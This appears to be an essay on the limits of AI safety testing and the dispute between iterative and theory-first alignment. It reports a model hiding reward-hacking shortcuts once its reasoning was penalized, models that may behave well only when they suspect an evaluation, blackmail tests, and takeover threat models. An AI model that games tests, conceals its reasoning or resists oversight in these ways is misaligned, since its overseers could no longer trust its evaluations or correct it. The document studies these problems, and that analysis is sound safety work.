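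Developers can easily lose sight of what a model is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This overoptimization damaged the measure people would have used to notice the problem. Google gives it as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

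### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose a system passes $n$ tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the probability of this is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean run is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean tests, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%, and after 10,000, below 0.03%. A single failure in $n$ tests raises the limit to about $4.7/n$.

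The rule needs no theory of how the system works, but it does require the tests to be independent draws from the situations that will arise in use, and safety tests rarely are. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios with 100 small variations each, and the variations almost always turn out alike, they provide little more evidence than 100 tests, and the limit is closer to 3% than to 0.03%. If the graders notice only half of all failures, the limit doubles. If developers keep adjusting the model until it passes, or train it on cases like the tests, a clean run mainly reflects that adjustment or training. A new version of the model needs new tests unless there is reason to think the old results still apply. The rule also doesn't cover attackers, because they don't choose their inputs at random.

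Language models add another difficulty, evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model may consider this possibility without behaving differently, but suppose, as a worst case, that it behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Only 400 of 10,000 failure-free tests would then be informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate when it suspects nothing would be 0.75%, which is 25 times the 0.03% that the rule of three would give if all 10,000 counted. Running more tests of the same kind would lower this limit only slowly, and the few that raised no suspicion might differ from ordinary use in other ways.

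As a precaution, Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training was complete before Anthropic published the blackmail tests. The models therefore could not remember the tests, but they could still notice that a scenario looked artificial. Developers can often tell from a model's written reasoning when it suspects this. That may not last, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

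### The case for iterating

If practice has led machine learning so far, perhaps it will also lead alignment. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical, often via dumb hacks and intuitions". It predicts that alignment will come the same way and expresses skepticism about attempts to solve the problem with elaborate proofs. Computer vision is a good precedent. In the 1980s many of its researchers treated sight as applied mathematics and worked on geometry and optimization, but the systems that eventually recognized objects well learned from large collections of images.

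Theory came first for diffusion models and for μP, so "basically all" is too strong. The precedent is also biased because it consists of techniques that survived by raising benchmark scores, and safety sometimes requires giving up some performance. Differential privacy and randomized smoothing both lower accuracy, so someone looking for higher scores would have discarded them. Researchers found them by deciding what to prove and then designing a method around the proof.

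A better argument from advocates of iteration is that nobody has a usable theory of alignment for large neural networks, and a guarantee can't protect anyone if nobody can produce it. Some researchers who once aimed at deep understanding have moved in this direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems on which it could measure progress. Anthropic's team has also shifted towards work that could improve safety within 18 months.

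People who accept that iteration has worked so far can still disagree, largely over how far that record can be extrapolated. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks that most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted as evhub, 2025).

### The first critical try

Nate Soares, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, argues that success in practice cannot be extrapolated to the case that matters most, an AI system that is able to take over. Developers can find out whether such a system will take over only by giving it the chance, and if they were wrong about it, they cannot try again. He compares this to testing a future dictator, Bob, by putting him in charge of a town. Bob may behave well while his neighbors can still remove him, but that is little evidence of what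 he will do once he commands the army.

A theory of how the system thinks could in principle connect the safe tests to the dangerous situation, but Soares is not optimistic about that either, because theories of complicated systems often fail the first time they meet new conditions. Newtonian mechanics made very accurate predictions for two centuries but would misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. So Soares's argument is as much a warning about relying on theory as a case for it. He concludes that humanity should stop building such systems and look for another route, at least until there is a mature science of AI.

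A reader replied with the example of the Wright brothers, who built aircraft that could fly before they worked out how to steer them. They kept improving their gliders, discovered that much of the published data was wrong, collected their own, and solved the problem of control once their gliders were good enough to practice on. The reply is persuasive about how engineers learn, but this way of learning depends on being able to recover from failures, as a glider pilot could, with luck, after a crash.

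The main disagreement is over whether the dangerous situation is really so different from everything that comes before it. If AI systems become more capable gradually, weaker ones may attempt smaller betrayals that people notice and survive, and developers can learn from these. The blackmail tests are meant to provide the same information in advance, by giving a model an apparent opportunity to do harm. This resembles Bob's trial as mayor, except that Bob may be persuaded that he already has the army. Evaluation awareness matters so much to the dispute because Soares's objection becomes stronger as models get better at recognizing staged opportunities.

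### Steam boilers and the need for theory

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment needs a science of how training data shape a network's internal structure. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently in new conditions. Ordinary tests may not reveal which of the two a developer has.

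They illustrate the danger with a result from Bayesian statistics. Suppose one solution $u$ is simple but slightly wrong, and another, $v$, is complicated and does what the developer intended. Write $\ell$ for a solution's loss and $\lambda$ for a measure of its complexity. Leaving out smaller terms, Bayesian inference from $n$ examples prefers the simple solution as long as

$$\frac{n}{\ln n}<\frac{\lambda_v-\lambda_u}{\ell_u-\ell_v}$$

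If the wrong solution's complexity is lower by 10 and its loss is higher by 0.001, the formula favors it until there are about 117,000 examples. A shortcut that fails only in rare cases raises the loss very little, so it can remain favored even with many examples. The formula describes Bayesian inference, but real networks learn by gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments on small transformers in which training also reached a simpler solution before a more complicated one. This makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show that it produces misaligned language models.

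They argue that trial and error is not enough, citing steam engines, which they say could not be made safe without a deeper understanding of thermodynamics. Tinkerers built the early engines, but as engineers raised pressures and temperatures, boilers exploded and killed people, and governments investigated.

The explosions and investigations are real, but it is doubtful that thermodynamics made boilers safe. A committee of the British Parliament recommended inspections and safety valves for steamboat boilers in 1817, seven years before Carnot published his theory of heat engines. The French government commissioned measurements of how steam pressure rises with temperature. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, with federal money, tested popular explanations of the explosions and refuted several, including the idea that overheated water turned into explosive hydrogen. Physicists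 had put thermodynamics into its modern form by the early 1850s, yet boiler explosions were still common in America in 1900. They became rare after engineers and governments adopted common rules for design and inspection. This history supports the need for careful measurements to find out why boilers failed, because everyday experience of running them had not shown this.

Nuclear reactors, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also mention, are a better example of theory coming first. Physicists had calculated how to control a chain reaction before they started one in 1942. They could do this because they already had equations for the process. AI developers are closer to the position of the Franklin Institute's boiler investigators, but at a disadvantage, because the investigators could burst a boiler on purpose, from a safe distance, and examine the pieces.
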